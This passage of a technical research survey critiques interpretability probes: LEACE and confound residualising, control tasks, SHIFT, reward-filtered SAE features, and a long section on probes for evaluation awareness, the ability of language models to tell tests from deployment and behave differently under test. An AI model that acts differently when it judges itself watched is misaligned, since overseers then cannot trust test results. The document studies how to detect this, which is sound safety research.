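| ARC | Inductive | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| ARC | Inductive | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| αNLI | Abductive | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| αNLI | Abductive | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The original values identify the type every time, but the residuals are −1 and 1 for all three types. The calculation gives these residuals regardless of why the entry is highest for LogiQA. The entry might respond to long passages, or it might determine whether the model reasons deductively.

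Including the other two confounds doesn't change this. The number of options depends only on the benchmark, so it adds no information. Response length varies within a benchmark, but least squares still makes the residuals average zero within each benchmark. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, whose penalty leaves a small part of the difference between the benchmark averages. With 250 tasks per benchmark and a penalty of 1, that part would be at most about 0.4% of the difference.

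### Why equal averages defeat a linear probe

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that if every class has the same average activation, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than the best one that ignores its input. This holds for every convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their losses.

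Let *x* be an activation, *k* its class and *μ*ₖ the average activation of that class. A linear classifier computes the scores *b* + *Wx*, and *L* is its loss. By convexity, the average loss within a class is at least the loss at that class's average:

average of *L*(*b* + *Wx*, *k*) over class *k* ≥ *L*(*b* + *Wμ*ₖ, *k*)

If all the class averages equal the same vector *μ*, the right-hand side becomes *L*(*b* + *Wμ*, *k*), the loss of a classifier that gives every input the scores *b* + *Wμ*. Averaging over the classes shows that for every linear classifier there is a constant one with an equal or lower loss. The best constant classifier predicts the class frequencies, which are one third each here, so its accuracy is 33.3%.

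The converse also holds. If no linear classifier can improve on a constant one for any convex loss, the class averages must be equal.

The theorem is about loss, so a linear rule can still classify better than chance when the class averages are equal. Suppose class A has the values −2, 1 and 1, and class B has 2, −1 and −1. Both average zero, yet a rule that assigns positive values to A and negative values to B is right in four of six cases. Logistic regression will not find this rule, because its loss on these values is lowest when the weight is zero. He, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about the AUC in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. Some linear rules may still give informative scores, but a probe fitted to the optimum gives every case the same score, so its AUC on the fitting data is exactly 0.5. They conclude that this result provides no evidence about new data.

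On held-out tasks the averages are only approximately equal, so accuracy should be close to chance, though not necessarily exactly at it. Accuracy can fall below chance if researchers fit the regression on all the tasks at once instead of within folds. The 33.5% result is about what the theorem predicts without any information about the model.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the benchmark among the confounds may have removed some real signal, and they leave a version without it to future work. This understates the problem, because the regression was certain to remove any difference between the average activations of the three types. The version they propose would regress out only the number of options and the response length. LogiQA and ARC would probably remain separable, given the third check, and the result would again be consistent with both explanations.

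### Erasing a concept that overlaps with another

The theorem is the basis of LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a method for removing a concept from activations. Subtracting class averages requires the class of every new input. LEACE instead learns a single transformation for all inputs:

1. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and are uncorrelated.
2. Find the directions in which the class averages differ, and remove them.
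3. Undo the rescaling.

Belrose and colleagues prove that this transformation causes the smallest mean squared change in the activations of any linear transformation that makes the class averages equal. With three classes it removes at most two directions, so removing two of Qwen's 5,120 would be enough to bring the reasoning probe to chance on the data used for fitting.

Erasure is more informative when the concept only partly overlaps with the label of interest. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from a language model's activations for short biographies. A linear classifier could then predict gender no better than by guessing, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Many professions included both men and women, so removing the average difference between the genders left most of the difference between professions intact.

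He and colleagues calculate how the damage grows with the overlap. In their main example, the task is to detect a collapsed lung from a chest X-ray, and the concept to erase is the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. Of the patients' images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The difference, β = 0.77, measures the overlap. Consider pairs of images in which one shows both the condition and a tube and the other shows neither. If a linear score's values are normally distributed with equal spread, and it separates the condition equally well with and without a tube, its AUC for these pairs after erasure is

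Φ((1 − β) × Φ⁻¹(AUC within a group))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and a group is all the images with a tube or all those without. For an AUC within groups of 0.90, the formula gives 0.90 at β = 0, about 0.62 at β = 0.77 and 0.50 at β = 1. The reasoning study corresponds to β = 1, where erasing one variable erases the other completely.

He and colleagues also propose an alternative that removes the difference due to the tube only among images with the same diagnosis. It recovered most of the accuracy lost to LEACE on the X-rays. But it requires examples of all four combinations, and the reasoning data contain no deductive tasks in αNLI format and no abductive tasks in LogiQA format.

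### Reasoning traces and steering

Sahoo and colleagues present two further results as independent support for their conclusion. For one, they compared the model's written reasoning, or trace, with short descriptions of how deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning proceed. They computed a vector for each text from the model's last layer and assigned each trace to the description with the most similar vector. The assigned type matched the benchmark's type in 42.5% of cases, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. They conclude that the model uses a largely uniform strategy.

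The agreement of 42.5% is low, but it is more than five standard deviations above chance. With 750 independent traces, guessing would give a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. The excess may come from the format, because in αNLI the model has to compare two hypotheses, and the description of abduction mentions competing explanations.

Low agreement also does not show that the strategy was uniform, because nobody tested whether the method can identify types of reasoning. The deductive description includes terms such as "modus ponens" that a model does not need to write to answer a logic question. If one description were closest to every trace, agreement would be 33.3% no matter how much the model's reasoning varied. Testing the method on traces that people had already classified would show how well it distinguishes the types. Even if the model wrote in a uniform style, it might still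 represent the type of problem.

The other result comes from steering, or adding a vector to the activations while the model generates its answer. The researchers subtracted the average activation for one type of reasoning from that for another and added the resulting vector at layer 32, on up to 15 tasks that the model had answered incorrectly. The model then answered 40.0% of them correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% with random vectors of the same length.

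Few steering studies include this comparison with random vectors. Without it, a recovery of 40.0% might have looked like a strong effect, even though almost any disturbance can change an answer, and a changed answer is sometimes correct by luck.

The test of the difference, however, has little power. The *p*-value is

*p* = (number of random vectors that did at least as well + 1) / (20 + 1)

If five of the 20 matched the targeted vector, *p* would be 6/21 = 0.286, the reported value. Even with no matches, *p* would be 1/21 = 0.048, so a single match makes the result non-significant at the 5% level. With 15 tasks, the difference between 40.0% and 31.7% is about one task. Such an experiment could easily miss a moderate effect.

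Accuracy is also an indirect measure, since a model could switch to another type of reasoning and still answer wrongly. How often the type of reasoning changed is a more relevant measure, but the study reports only that targeted and random vectors had comparable effects on it. In another test, the researchers added two vectors at once, and the output became incoherent every time, for both targeted and random pairs. The disturbance was too large, so the test doesn't show whether a smaller one would have had a specific effect.

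A significant result would not have solved the original problem either, because the steering vector is the difference between two benchmark averages and so contains any differences in both format and reasoning. The evidence therefore does not support the claim that the separation is *entirely* due to format. The study does establish that accuracy on data collected this way cannot show that the model represents types of reasoning.

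### Random-label control tasks

A common check on probes is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced to measure how much a probe can memorise. In their main example, a probe predicts each word's part of speech. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising individual words and memorising the tag of each. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

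| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network probe is much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the activations. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. With the linear probe, the first layer of the language model ELMo gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4).

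Random labels cannot show whether the reasoning probe used the type of reasoning or the benchmark, because they break the activations' link with both. If each of the 750 tasks received a random type, nothing the probe learned from the training tasks would help with new ones, and its accuracy would be about 33%. Its selectivity would be about 67 points, far higher than that of the linear probe for parts of speech. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, states that high selectivity indicates that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property", but this probe could have high selectivity by using the benchmark alone.

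Researchers have criticised control tasks for other reasons. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language because it always gives a word such as "love" the same tag, although the word can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the activations came from a random network, so it depends on the activations as well as the probe's capacity. A control task that fixed both problems would still not detect the confound.

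Control labels can reveal a confound if researchers build them around it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict success or failure from the activations in a model's written reasoning. The success rate varies with an activation's position in the text, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, so they must detect something besides position. The average advantage in AUC was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

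Randomly assigning each benchmark in the reasoning data a different type would only rename the classes. The probe would again reach 100% and its selectivity would be zero, which would show that the benchmark alone can account for the score. Shuffling the types within each benchmark would change nothing, because every task in a benchmark has the same type. Shuffling labels within each position works as a control because successes and failures occur at the same positions.

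### SHIFT

When the labels cannot separate two explanations, the missing information has to come from elsewhere. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use a person's judgment about what each learned feature responds to. Their method, SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming), removes unwanted information from a classifier built on a language model:

1. Find the SAE features that most affect the classifier's predictions, by estimating how much the predictions change when each feature is set to zero.
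2. Have a person look at the text on which each feature is active and at the words it promotes, and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features removed.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by gender and profession. Their training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could fit the labels equally well by learning to predict either gender or profession. LEACE would not help here, because equalizing the average activations for the two genders would also equalize them for the two professions.

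For the small language model Pythia-70M, the method identified 67 important features, of which the researchers judged 55 irrelevant to profession. For the larger Gemma-2-2B, they judged 43 of 46 irrelevant. They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The worst group in the table is whichever of these four had the lowest accuracy:

| Classifier | Pythia, profession | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, profession | Gemma, worst group |
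|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

The original classifiers had mostly learned gender. Pythia's predictions matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, and this fell to 52.0% after SHIFT and retraining. Gender still predicted every training label, but retraining did not bring the bias back because the remaining features contained little information about gender. The final classifiers were almost as good as ones trained on balanced data.

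This result depended on the features. Marks and colleagues tried the same procedure with single neurons and gave up because almost none had a clear meaning. Even when they used the balanced labels to choose 55 neurons to remove from Pythia, the model's accuracy on the worst group was only 41.5%.

SHIFT therefore relies on two kinds of information that the biographies don't contain. A person knows that pronouns are irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse. The SAE was trained on general text, in which gender and profession vary separately, so it could learn a different feature for each.

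### The Bias in Bios dispute

Critics argue that the task is too easy to show that SHIFT works, because the unwanted information is largely in individual words such as "he" and "she". They repeated the Pythia experiment but removed only the ten irrelevant features at the embedding layer, which represents each token before the network has processed any context. This gave an accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, close to the 88.5% and 76.0% that Marks and colleagues achieved by removing all 55 features. Removing only the 45 features from later parts of the network gave 84% and 58.5%.

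A classifier can also work without the SAE. The critics deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training data and trained an ordinary probe on Pythia's first layer. Its accuracy was 93.7% overall and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. However, a probe on layer 4, which the original experiment used, reached only 86.5%.

These results show that a list of words does as well as SHIFT on this task, not that SHIFT fails. Success on the task is therefore weak evidence that SHIFT can separate concepts that have no such list. The critics note that later studies have found promising results on more complex datasets, although these datasets are also far from the distinctions that matter most for safety, such as the one between doing what a person wants and doing what merely looks good to them.

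Types of reasoning would be a harder test. A person could probably recognise and remove features for science vocabulary or for the layout of the answer options. They would have more trouble deciding whether to remove a feature that responds to "if" and "then", since these words are typical of logic puzzles but people also use them to express deductions. Marks and colleagues could check the outcome of their choices on male nurses and female professors. A comparable check here would need tasks that vary the type of reasoning and the format separately, which Sahoo and colleagues also recommend for future benchmarks.

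## Tests and ordinary use: crossing context with prompt format

Developers test language models before release and assume that the models will behave the same way in deployment. This assumption fails if a model can tell tests from deployment and answers differently during tests. Researchers call the ability to tell them apart evaluation awareness, and several groups report that probes can read it from activations. Test prompts usually look different from prompts that users write, so context and format are confounded in these groups' data, much as label and source were in the benchmarks for types of reasoning. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) therefore varied the context and format of prompts separately.

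### A probe built from yes-or-no questions

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built their main probe from 203 questions asking the model whether it was being evaluated. Each question appeared once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and they used the average difference between the two versions' activations as the probe's direction. To score a new prompt, they projected each token's activation onto this direction and averaged the results.

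Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which labels each prompt as coming from testing or deployment. The probe's AUC was 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for random directions. They concluded that the probe had found a meaningful representation. Across four sets of deception tests, it also classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts as tests. However, some of the user queries it mistook for tests resembled benchmark mathematics problems.

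Length and special characters are weak baselines for these 400 prompts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier on word counts alone that separated the same prompts with an AUC of 0.993. The test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real requests, so words such as "choices" distinguish the two. Noël points out that comparing this classifier with the probe is unfair, because the classifier learned from this dataset's labels and the probe did not. Still, the result shows that a high score on these prompts could come from their format.

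The random directions were also a weak control because Nguyen and colleagues tested them at only one layer, but chose the best of 80 layers for their own direction using the same 400 prompts. Noël chose the best layer for a meaningless direction in the same way, using data from a later study that had built yes-or-no probes for four smaller models. To make this direction, Noël randomly decided for each question whether to subtract "no" from "yes" or the reverse. The resulting AUC was between 70% and 116% as far from 0.5 as the published AUC. This may not hold for a 70-billion-parameter model, but it shows how much the choice of layer can contribute.

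### Filling the four cells

Devbunova defines context by a prompt's purpose, which is either to test a capability or to help a user. Format is the layout, either a fixed template or free text. Crossing the two gives four cells:

| Format | Evaluation context | Deployment context |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT queries rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual | ShareGPT queries as users wrote them |

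MMLU tests general knowledge, ARC tests school science, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. MuTual tests reasoning about dialogues, and ShareGPT is a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT.

To fill the cell for deployment prompts in benchmark format, Devbunova sorted the ShareGPT queries by the benchmark they could fit and dropped those that fit none. Devbunova then had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each remaining query in that benchmark's style, for example as a question with exactly four answer options, with instructions to preserve the user's task and not mention an evaluation.

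The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, and the ShareGPT queries only 113. Devbunova therefore sampled queries to match the length distribution of the benchmark questions, with 1,076 prompts of each kind. The other two cells were not matched in this way, and the rewritten queries were slightly longer and the MuTual lines shorter.

### What crossing separates

Suppose one entry of the activation has these averages in the four cells (the values are made up):

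| Format | Evaluation | Deployment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Casual | 4 | 2 | 3 |

A study that compares benchmark questions with user queries has only the cells with 9 and 2. The difference of 7 could come from either context or format, and residualising on format would remove all of it, as in the study of reasoning types.

With all four cells, the context effect is 2 in both rows and the format effect is 5 in both columns. Residualising now preserves the context difference of 2, because subtracting 8 from the benchmark row and 3 from the casual row leaves 1 for evaluation and −1 for deployment in both formats. The four cells can also reveal an interaction, where the effect of context depends on the format. There is none here, since the context effect is the same in both rows.

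A probe can follow format when format and context conflict, even if the entry it reads also carries information about context. With the same numbers, a probe trained only on the cells with 9 and 2 would put its threshold halfway between them, at 5.5. It would then misclassify the rewritten queries (7) as evaluation and the casual test prompts (4) as deployment. Such errors show that the probe relied on format, but not that the activations lack information about context.

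### The results in each cell

Devbunova trained logistic regressions on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, read at the last token of the prompt. One probe learned from the two usual cells, benchmark questions and unchanged ShareGPT queries. Another learned from all four. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each classified as evaluation at layer 24, below the percentages expected from a probe that follows only one of the two variables:

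| Probe | Benchmark, evaluation | Casual, evaluation | Casual, deployment | Benchmark, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if it follows context | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected if it follows format | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Trained on two cells | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Trained on four cells | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The probe trained on two cells follows prompt format almost perfectly, and the results were nearly the same at the other layers. A probe that tracked context would give the same results on the two training cells as one that tracked format, so only the cells where context and format conflict show which one the probe tracks.

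These percentages depend on the threshold, so they could miss a small effect of context. All the casual prompts fell on the deployment side, but the MuTual lines might still have scored higher than the ShareGPT queries. An AUC calculated separately within each format would show whether they did.

The result also doesn't apply directly to Nguyen and colleagues' probe. Devbunova trained the two-cell probe on prompts that differed in format, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of identical questions with different answers. In their data, the format confound appeared only in the test set.

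A format-sensitive probe can cause problems in later work that uses it. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) used Nguyen and colleagues' released probe to choose rewrites of test prompts that seemed more like deployment. If the probe's score mostly reflects format, this procedure will favour casual wording whether or not the new prompt is more realistic.

### Traces of rewriting and prompts that read as tests

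DeepSeek-V3 wrote every prompt in one of the four cells and none in the others, so its style could have affected the results. Devbunova tested this for the two-cell probe by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite user queries in a formal tone without changing their layout. The probe classified almost none of these as evaluation. When DeepSeek-V3 used both a formal tone and a benchmark layout, the probe classified 88% to 91% as evaluation. So neither rewriting in general nor formal language explains the 94.5%.

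However, small traces of prompt format did affect the probe's classifications. Some rewrites contained an "Answer:" field, sometimes already filled in. Before Devbunova removed these fields, the probe classified only 55% to 70% of the rewritten multiple-choice questions as evaluation. Because the probe reads the last token, it may be especially sensitive to how a prompt ends.

The meaning of the labels is a harder problem, because a four-option question with no explanation reads like a test even if it began as a user's request. If a model infers from the layout that it is being tested, format is a mediator of evaluation awareness, and a probe for that inference *should* respond to the rewritten queries. The 94.5% would then be a mistake about where the prompts came from, but not about how they appear to the model. That result still counts against using the probe as a monitor to distinguish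 real tests from real use.

The MuTual cell has the opposite problem, because the opening line of a dialogue gives little sign of being part of a test without the question that normally follows. Devbunova calls it an approximation. A probe for evaluation awareness could reasonably classify such lines as deployment, so the 0% in this cell is weak evidence that the probe failed.

Better cells would make the purpose clear without relying on the layout. For instance, a teacher might ask an assistant to check a multiple-choice question before giving it to a class, or a casual message might say that its author is testing the model. But a probe could still detect the words added to state the purpose.

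### Training on one format and testing on the other

Devbunova concludes from the four-cell probe that activations contain a signal for context that a probe can learn once format no longer predicts the label. The probe is highly accurate on a held-out 20% of the prompts, but these came from the same four sources as the training data. Both deployment cells come from ShareGPT and neither evaluation cell does, so the label still matches whether a prompt originally came from ShareGPT.

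A linear probe could succeed without any general signal for context. If the average activations of the four cells do not lie in one plane, a flat boundary can divide them into any two groups, so a probe that can tell the sources apart could also learn an arbitrary label. One control would be to train a probe to separate benchmark questions and unchanged user queries from MuTual lines and rewritten queries, a grouping that corresponds to neither context nor format. If that probe did equally well, the success of the four-cell probe would be weak evidence of a general context signal.

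Transfer across cells is a stricter test. A researcher would train the probe on evaluation and deployment prompts in benchmark format, test it on the two casual cells, and then repeat this with the formats swapped. A probe that had learned to recognise DeepSeek-V3's style would fail on the casual prompts, since neither casual cell contains rewritten text, but one that had learned a signal for context that works the same way in both formats would transfer.

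The AUC is a better measure of transfer than accuracy. In the made-up example, a probe trained on the benchmark row would put its threshold at 8. Both casual cells lie below it, at 4 and 2, so the probe would classify every casual prompt as deployment. The AUC would still show that the evaluation prompts score higher than the deployment prompts.

The four-cell probe's results on safety tests also suggest that it had not learned a general signal. AdvBench and HarmBench are sets of harmful requests used to test models, yet the probe classified none of 920 prompts from them as evaluation. This may be because the prompts resemble requests from users, but they come from tests, as the MuTual lines do.

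In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used Devbunova's prompts to test probes built with Nguyen and colleagues' method. They built the probes from separate contrastive prompts for ten Gemma models, so none had learned to recognise the four cells. The AUC at each model's best layer was between 0.63 and 0.75, but the average over all layers was only 0.46 to 0.60. Choosing the best of 25 or more layers after seeing the results raises the score, so this is weak evidence for a signal that remains when context and format are crossed.

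When Nayan and colleagues asked models directly whether a prompt came from an evaluation, the highest AUC on the crossed prompts was 0.622, compared with 0.714 on ordinary transcripts. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's AUC fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Part of the drop may come from the labels, since the text of a multiple-choice question doesn't show that it was once a user's request.

Changing every prompt's format in the same way is not a substitute for crossing context with format. Nayan and colleagues also trained a probe on the Situational Awareness Dataset and found that its AUC stayed at 0.98 or above after several rewrites of the prompts. They concluded that the signal does not depend on format. But three of the rewrites only added a fixed passage before or after the prompt, so the test prompts were still multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts were still user requests.

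### Sixteen matched pairs

Researchers can write pairs of prompts that differ only in context, instead of filling all four cells. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) uses 16 such pairs from an earlier study. Both prompts in a pair contain the same task, but one tells the model it is talking to a real user and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. Heidari and colleagues describe the pairs as matched in style, length and topic.

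For each of six models, they averaged the differences between the last-token activations:

*v* = (1/16) Σ (*a*(deployment prompt) − *a*(evaluation prompt))

If an activation is the sum of a task part and a context part, the task part is the same in both prompts and cancels when one activation is subtracted from the other. Matching the prompts by task therefore prevents topic, length or layout from affecting the direction through differences between the training prompts. Unlike residualising, matching doesn't require researchers to measure these properties or to know whether their effects are linear.

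Matching the training pairs does not remove confounds from the test data. Heidari and colleagues tested the probe on prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The probe reached an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets differ in topic, style and length, but think these differences are unlikely to dominate a direction built from matched pairs.

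This argument is incomplete, because a model may associate the word "evaluator" with formal or structured text. Even with matched pairs, the direction would then point partly towards that kind of text. MASK prompts could therefore score as evaluation because of their style. Testing the probe on Devbunova's four cells would help show whether this happens.

The results for one of the six models, Nemotron3-49B, are a reason for caution. When Heidari and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over all tokens, the AUC in the middle layers was about 0.3, so the probe ranked the MASK prompts as more like deployment than the real conversations were. It ranked prompts from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the benchmarks they had used to set the threshold, as less like deployment than the real conversations. A direction that represents being tested should place all three benchmarks on the same side of the real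 conversations.

Steering gives some evidence that the direction is related to being tested. Heidari and colleagues steered four models and used another model to rate, from 0 to 3, how strongly the output showed awareness of an evaluation. Subtracting the direction, which pushes activations towards the evaluation side, raised this rating in three of the four models. The largest increase in each of these three was between about 0.2 and 1.5 points, while the fourth model's results were irregular. These results don't show that the same information separates MASK from WildChat.

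*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) matches sentences from a model's own reasoning instead of matching prompts. For six of its probes, the positive examples are sentences in which the model first mentions that it may be in a test. The negative examples have the same length and format but come from reasoning that never mentions a test. The probes read the token before each sentence, so they cannot use the sentence's words. All the reasoning comes from benchmark prompts, which removes the contrast between benchmarks and chat. But if the model mentions tests more often on some benchmarks than on others, a probe could still learn to recognise those benchmarks.

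### How many wordings a probe needs

Varying how the pairs express the context matters more than adding pairs. Noël wrote six descriptions of an evaluation and six of deployment, combined them in all 36 ways, and placed the same tasks after each. Directions built from the same combination but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Directions from different combinations had an average similarity of 0.37.

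A single task was enough to reproduce a combination's direction almost exactly, and only 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the combinations. Adding more tasks with the same wording therefore gives a more precise estimate of that wording's effect, but provides little information about evaluation in general.

The choice of wording can reverse a conclusion. Noël correlated the probes' scores with model size across four Qwen2.5 models. The correlation was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15, and it ranged from −0.99 to 0.94. The two published studies that Noël re-examined had reported opposite trends, and both results fell within this range. Extreme correlations are easy to get with four models, but each combination gave a similar trend when Noël repeated the analysis on separate halves of the test prompts. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably would take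 about nine wordings, even if the models differ as much as the published scores suggest.

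## Good and bad reasoning: a dictionary trained on reward-filtered text

The probes for evaluation awareness depended on labels that researchers had built into the prompts. Reinforcement learning produces labels as a by-product, because it scores the texts a model writes. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) used such scores to sort solutions into good and bad reasoning, then trained an SAE on both. Some of its features seemed to separate good from bad reasoning well, but they attribute most of the separation to whether a solution was complete. Their caution is justified, although their controls don't show how much of the separation completeness explains.

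### Solutions sorted by reward

The solutions came from a public collection produced with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which a model writes several answers to each problem and learns to favour those with above-average rewards. The rewards ranged from −1 to 3. Nagilla and colleagues classed solutions with a reward of at least 2 as good reasoning and those with a reward of at most 0.5 as bad, and dropped the rest. They also removed non-English, very short and incoherent solutions. Their main set has 1,000 good solutions, with an average reward of 2.83, and 1,000 bad ones, with an average of 0.06.

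The researchers trained an SAE with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's layer 22 activations for these texts. The training objective does not include the reward, so the reward could affect the SAE only through the choice of texts. Even that influence is limited, because they kept both good and bad solutions and mainly removed the middling ones.

A reward is also a rough measure of reasoning. Mathematical texts often put the final answer in a box. If the program that assigned the rewards looked for the answer there, a sound solution without a box would count as bad reasoning, and the label would partly measure completeness. Completeness could also be a mediator, since a model that reasons badly may never reach an answer.

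### Silhouette scores

The silhouette score is calculated from each point's average distance to its own class, *a*, and its average distance to the other class, *b*. The score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), averaged over all points. It is close to 1 when the classes form tight clusters that are far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap.

The silhouette score was 0.005 using all 16,384 features. The researchers then kept only the features whose individual silhouette scores were above 0.1 and projected them with UMAP, which maps points to a few dimensions while keeping near neighbours together. The score rose to 0.79.

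Neither number measures how well the features predict the class. Suppose 16,384 independent features each have a standard deviation of 1 within a class, and only one has a mean that differs between the classes, by 6 units. You could identify the class from that feature alone almost every time. But the average squared distance between two solutions would be 32,768 within a class and 32,804 between classes, which gives a silhouette of about 0.0005. So a classifier could be excellent even if the full dictionary scores only 0.005.

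The same applies to *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025), which used silhouette scores to evaluate an SAE trained on individual reasoning steps. Steps that re-examined earlier work differed only modestly from steps that switched to a new approach, but a probe might still tell them apart.

The 0.79, by contrast, may be too high, because UMAP can exaggerate the gaps between groups and the researchers had chosen the features for the property that the score measures.

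### Selecting and scoring on the same data

A dictionary of random features shows how selection can inflate a score. Suppose each of 16,384 features is on (1) or off (0) by the toss of a coin, and a researcher selects features using three good and three bad solutions:

| Feature | Three good solutions | Three bad solutions | Selected | Three new good solutions | Three new bad solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
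| A | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | Yes | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| B | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | No | | |
| C | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| D | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | No | | |

A feature has a 1 in 64 chance of being on for exactly the three good solutions and the same chance of being on for exactly the three bad ones, so about 512 features will separate the classes perfectly. On these features, all the good solutions are identical and so are all the bad ones, which gives a silhouette of 1. The silhouette on the full dictionary is close to 0. On new solutions, the selected features are again on or off at random, so their silhouette is also close to 0.

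In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call this mistake double dipping. They selected voxels using a complete set of brain recordings, then divided the recordings into training and test data. A classifier could apparently tell which kind of object people were looking at, and which of two tasks they were doing, with over 90% accuracy. They got equivalent results when they replaced the recordings with random numbers. When they selected voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real recordings, it fell to chance for the task but only to about 75% for the kind of object, so part of the original result was genuine.

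Cross-validation does not help if the features are selected first, using all the labels. In *Cross-Validation Gone Wrong*, a classifier reached a cross-validated accuracy of about 61% using the two random features that correlated best with the labels in the full dataset. A statistics textbook quoted in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) advises leaving out the test cases before any selection. It exempts initial screening that ignores the labels, which seems to include training an SAE. However, the 2019 study warns that such steps can also cause bias.

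Chance differences between the classes are much smaller with 1,000 solutions in each class than with three. The best of 16,384 coin-toss features would then have a silhouette below 0.02, far short of the threshold of 0.1. If Nagilla and colleagues selected features on all 2,000 solutions, the selected features probably differ between these two classes. Because of the selection, though, 0.79 is a poor estimate of how well the features would separate new solutions. Selecting features on half of the solutions and scoring them on the other half would give a better estimate, but they don't report such a test.

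### Predicting the reward from text and structure

A real difference may still be a difference in form. To test for this, the researchers trained logistic regressions that received no activations. The ones trained on text used TF-IDF, which counts words and short phrases and gives more weight to those that occur in few texts.

| Predictors | Cross-validated AUC |
|---|---|
| Full text | 0.84 ± 0.03 |
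| Text without digits | 0.85 ± 0.02 |
| Text without answer and structure cues | 0.83 ± 0.03 |
| Text without digits or cues | 0.83 ± 0.02 |
| Length, closed reasoning block and boxed answer | 0.70 ± 0.20 |
| Length only | 0.60 |

On a separate held-out set, the full-text classifier reached 0.75. A plain word count can therefore predict the reward label fairly well.

Structural cues differ clearly between good and bad solutions. A boxed answer appears in 99% of good solutions and 69% of bad ones, and the reasoning block is closed in 100% of good solutions and 83% of bad ones. For a binary cue, the AUC is (1 + its rate in good solutions − its rate in bad ones) / 2, which gives 0.65 for the boxed answer alone and about 0.59 for the closed block alone.

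Features that detect such cues could easily pass the study's selection. Given these percentages, a feature that was on exactly when a solution contained a box would have a silhouette score of 0.19, nearly twice the threshold. Some of the selected features might therefore detect only a finished answer.

However, the box doesn't help identify most of the bad solutions. Of the roughly 320 solutions without a box, 310 are bad, so a missing box almost always means the solution is bad. But the other 690 bad solutions do have a box.

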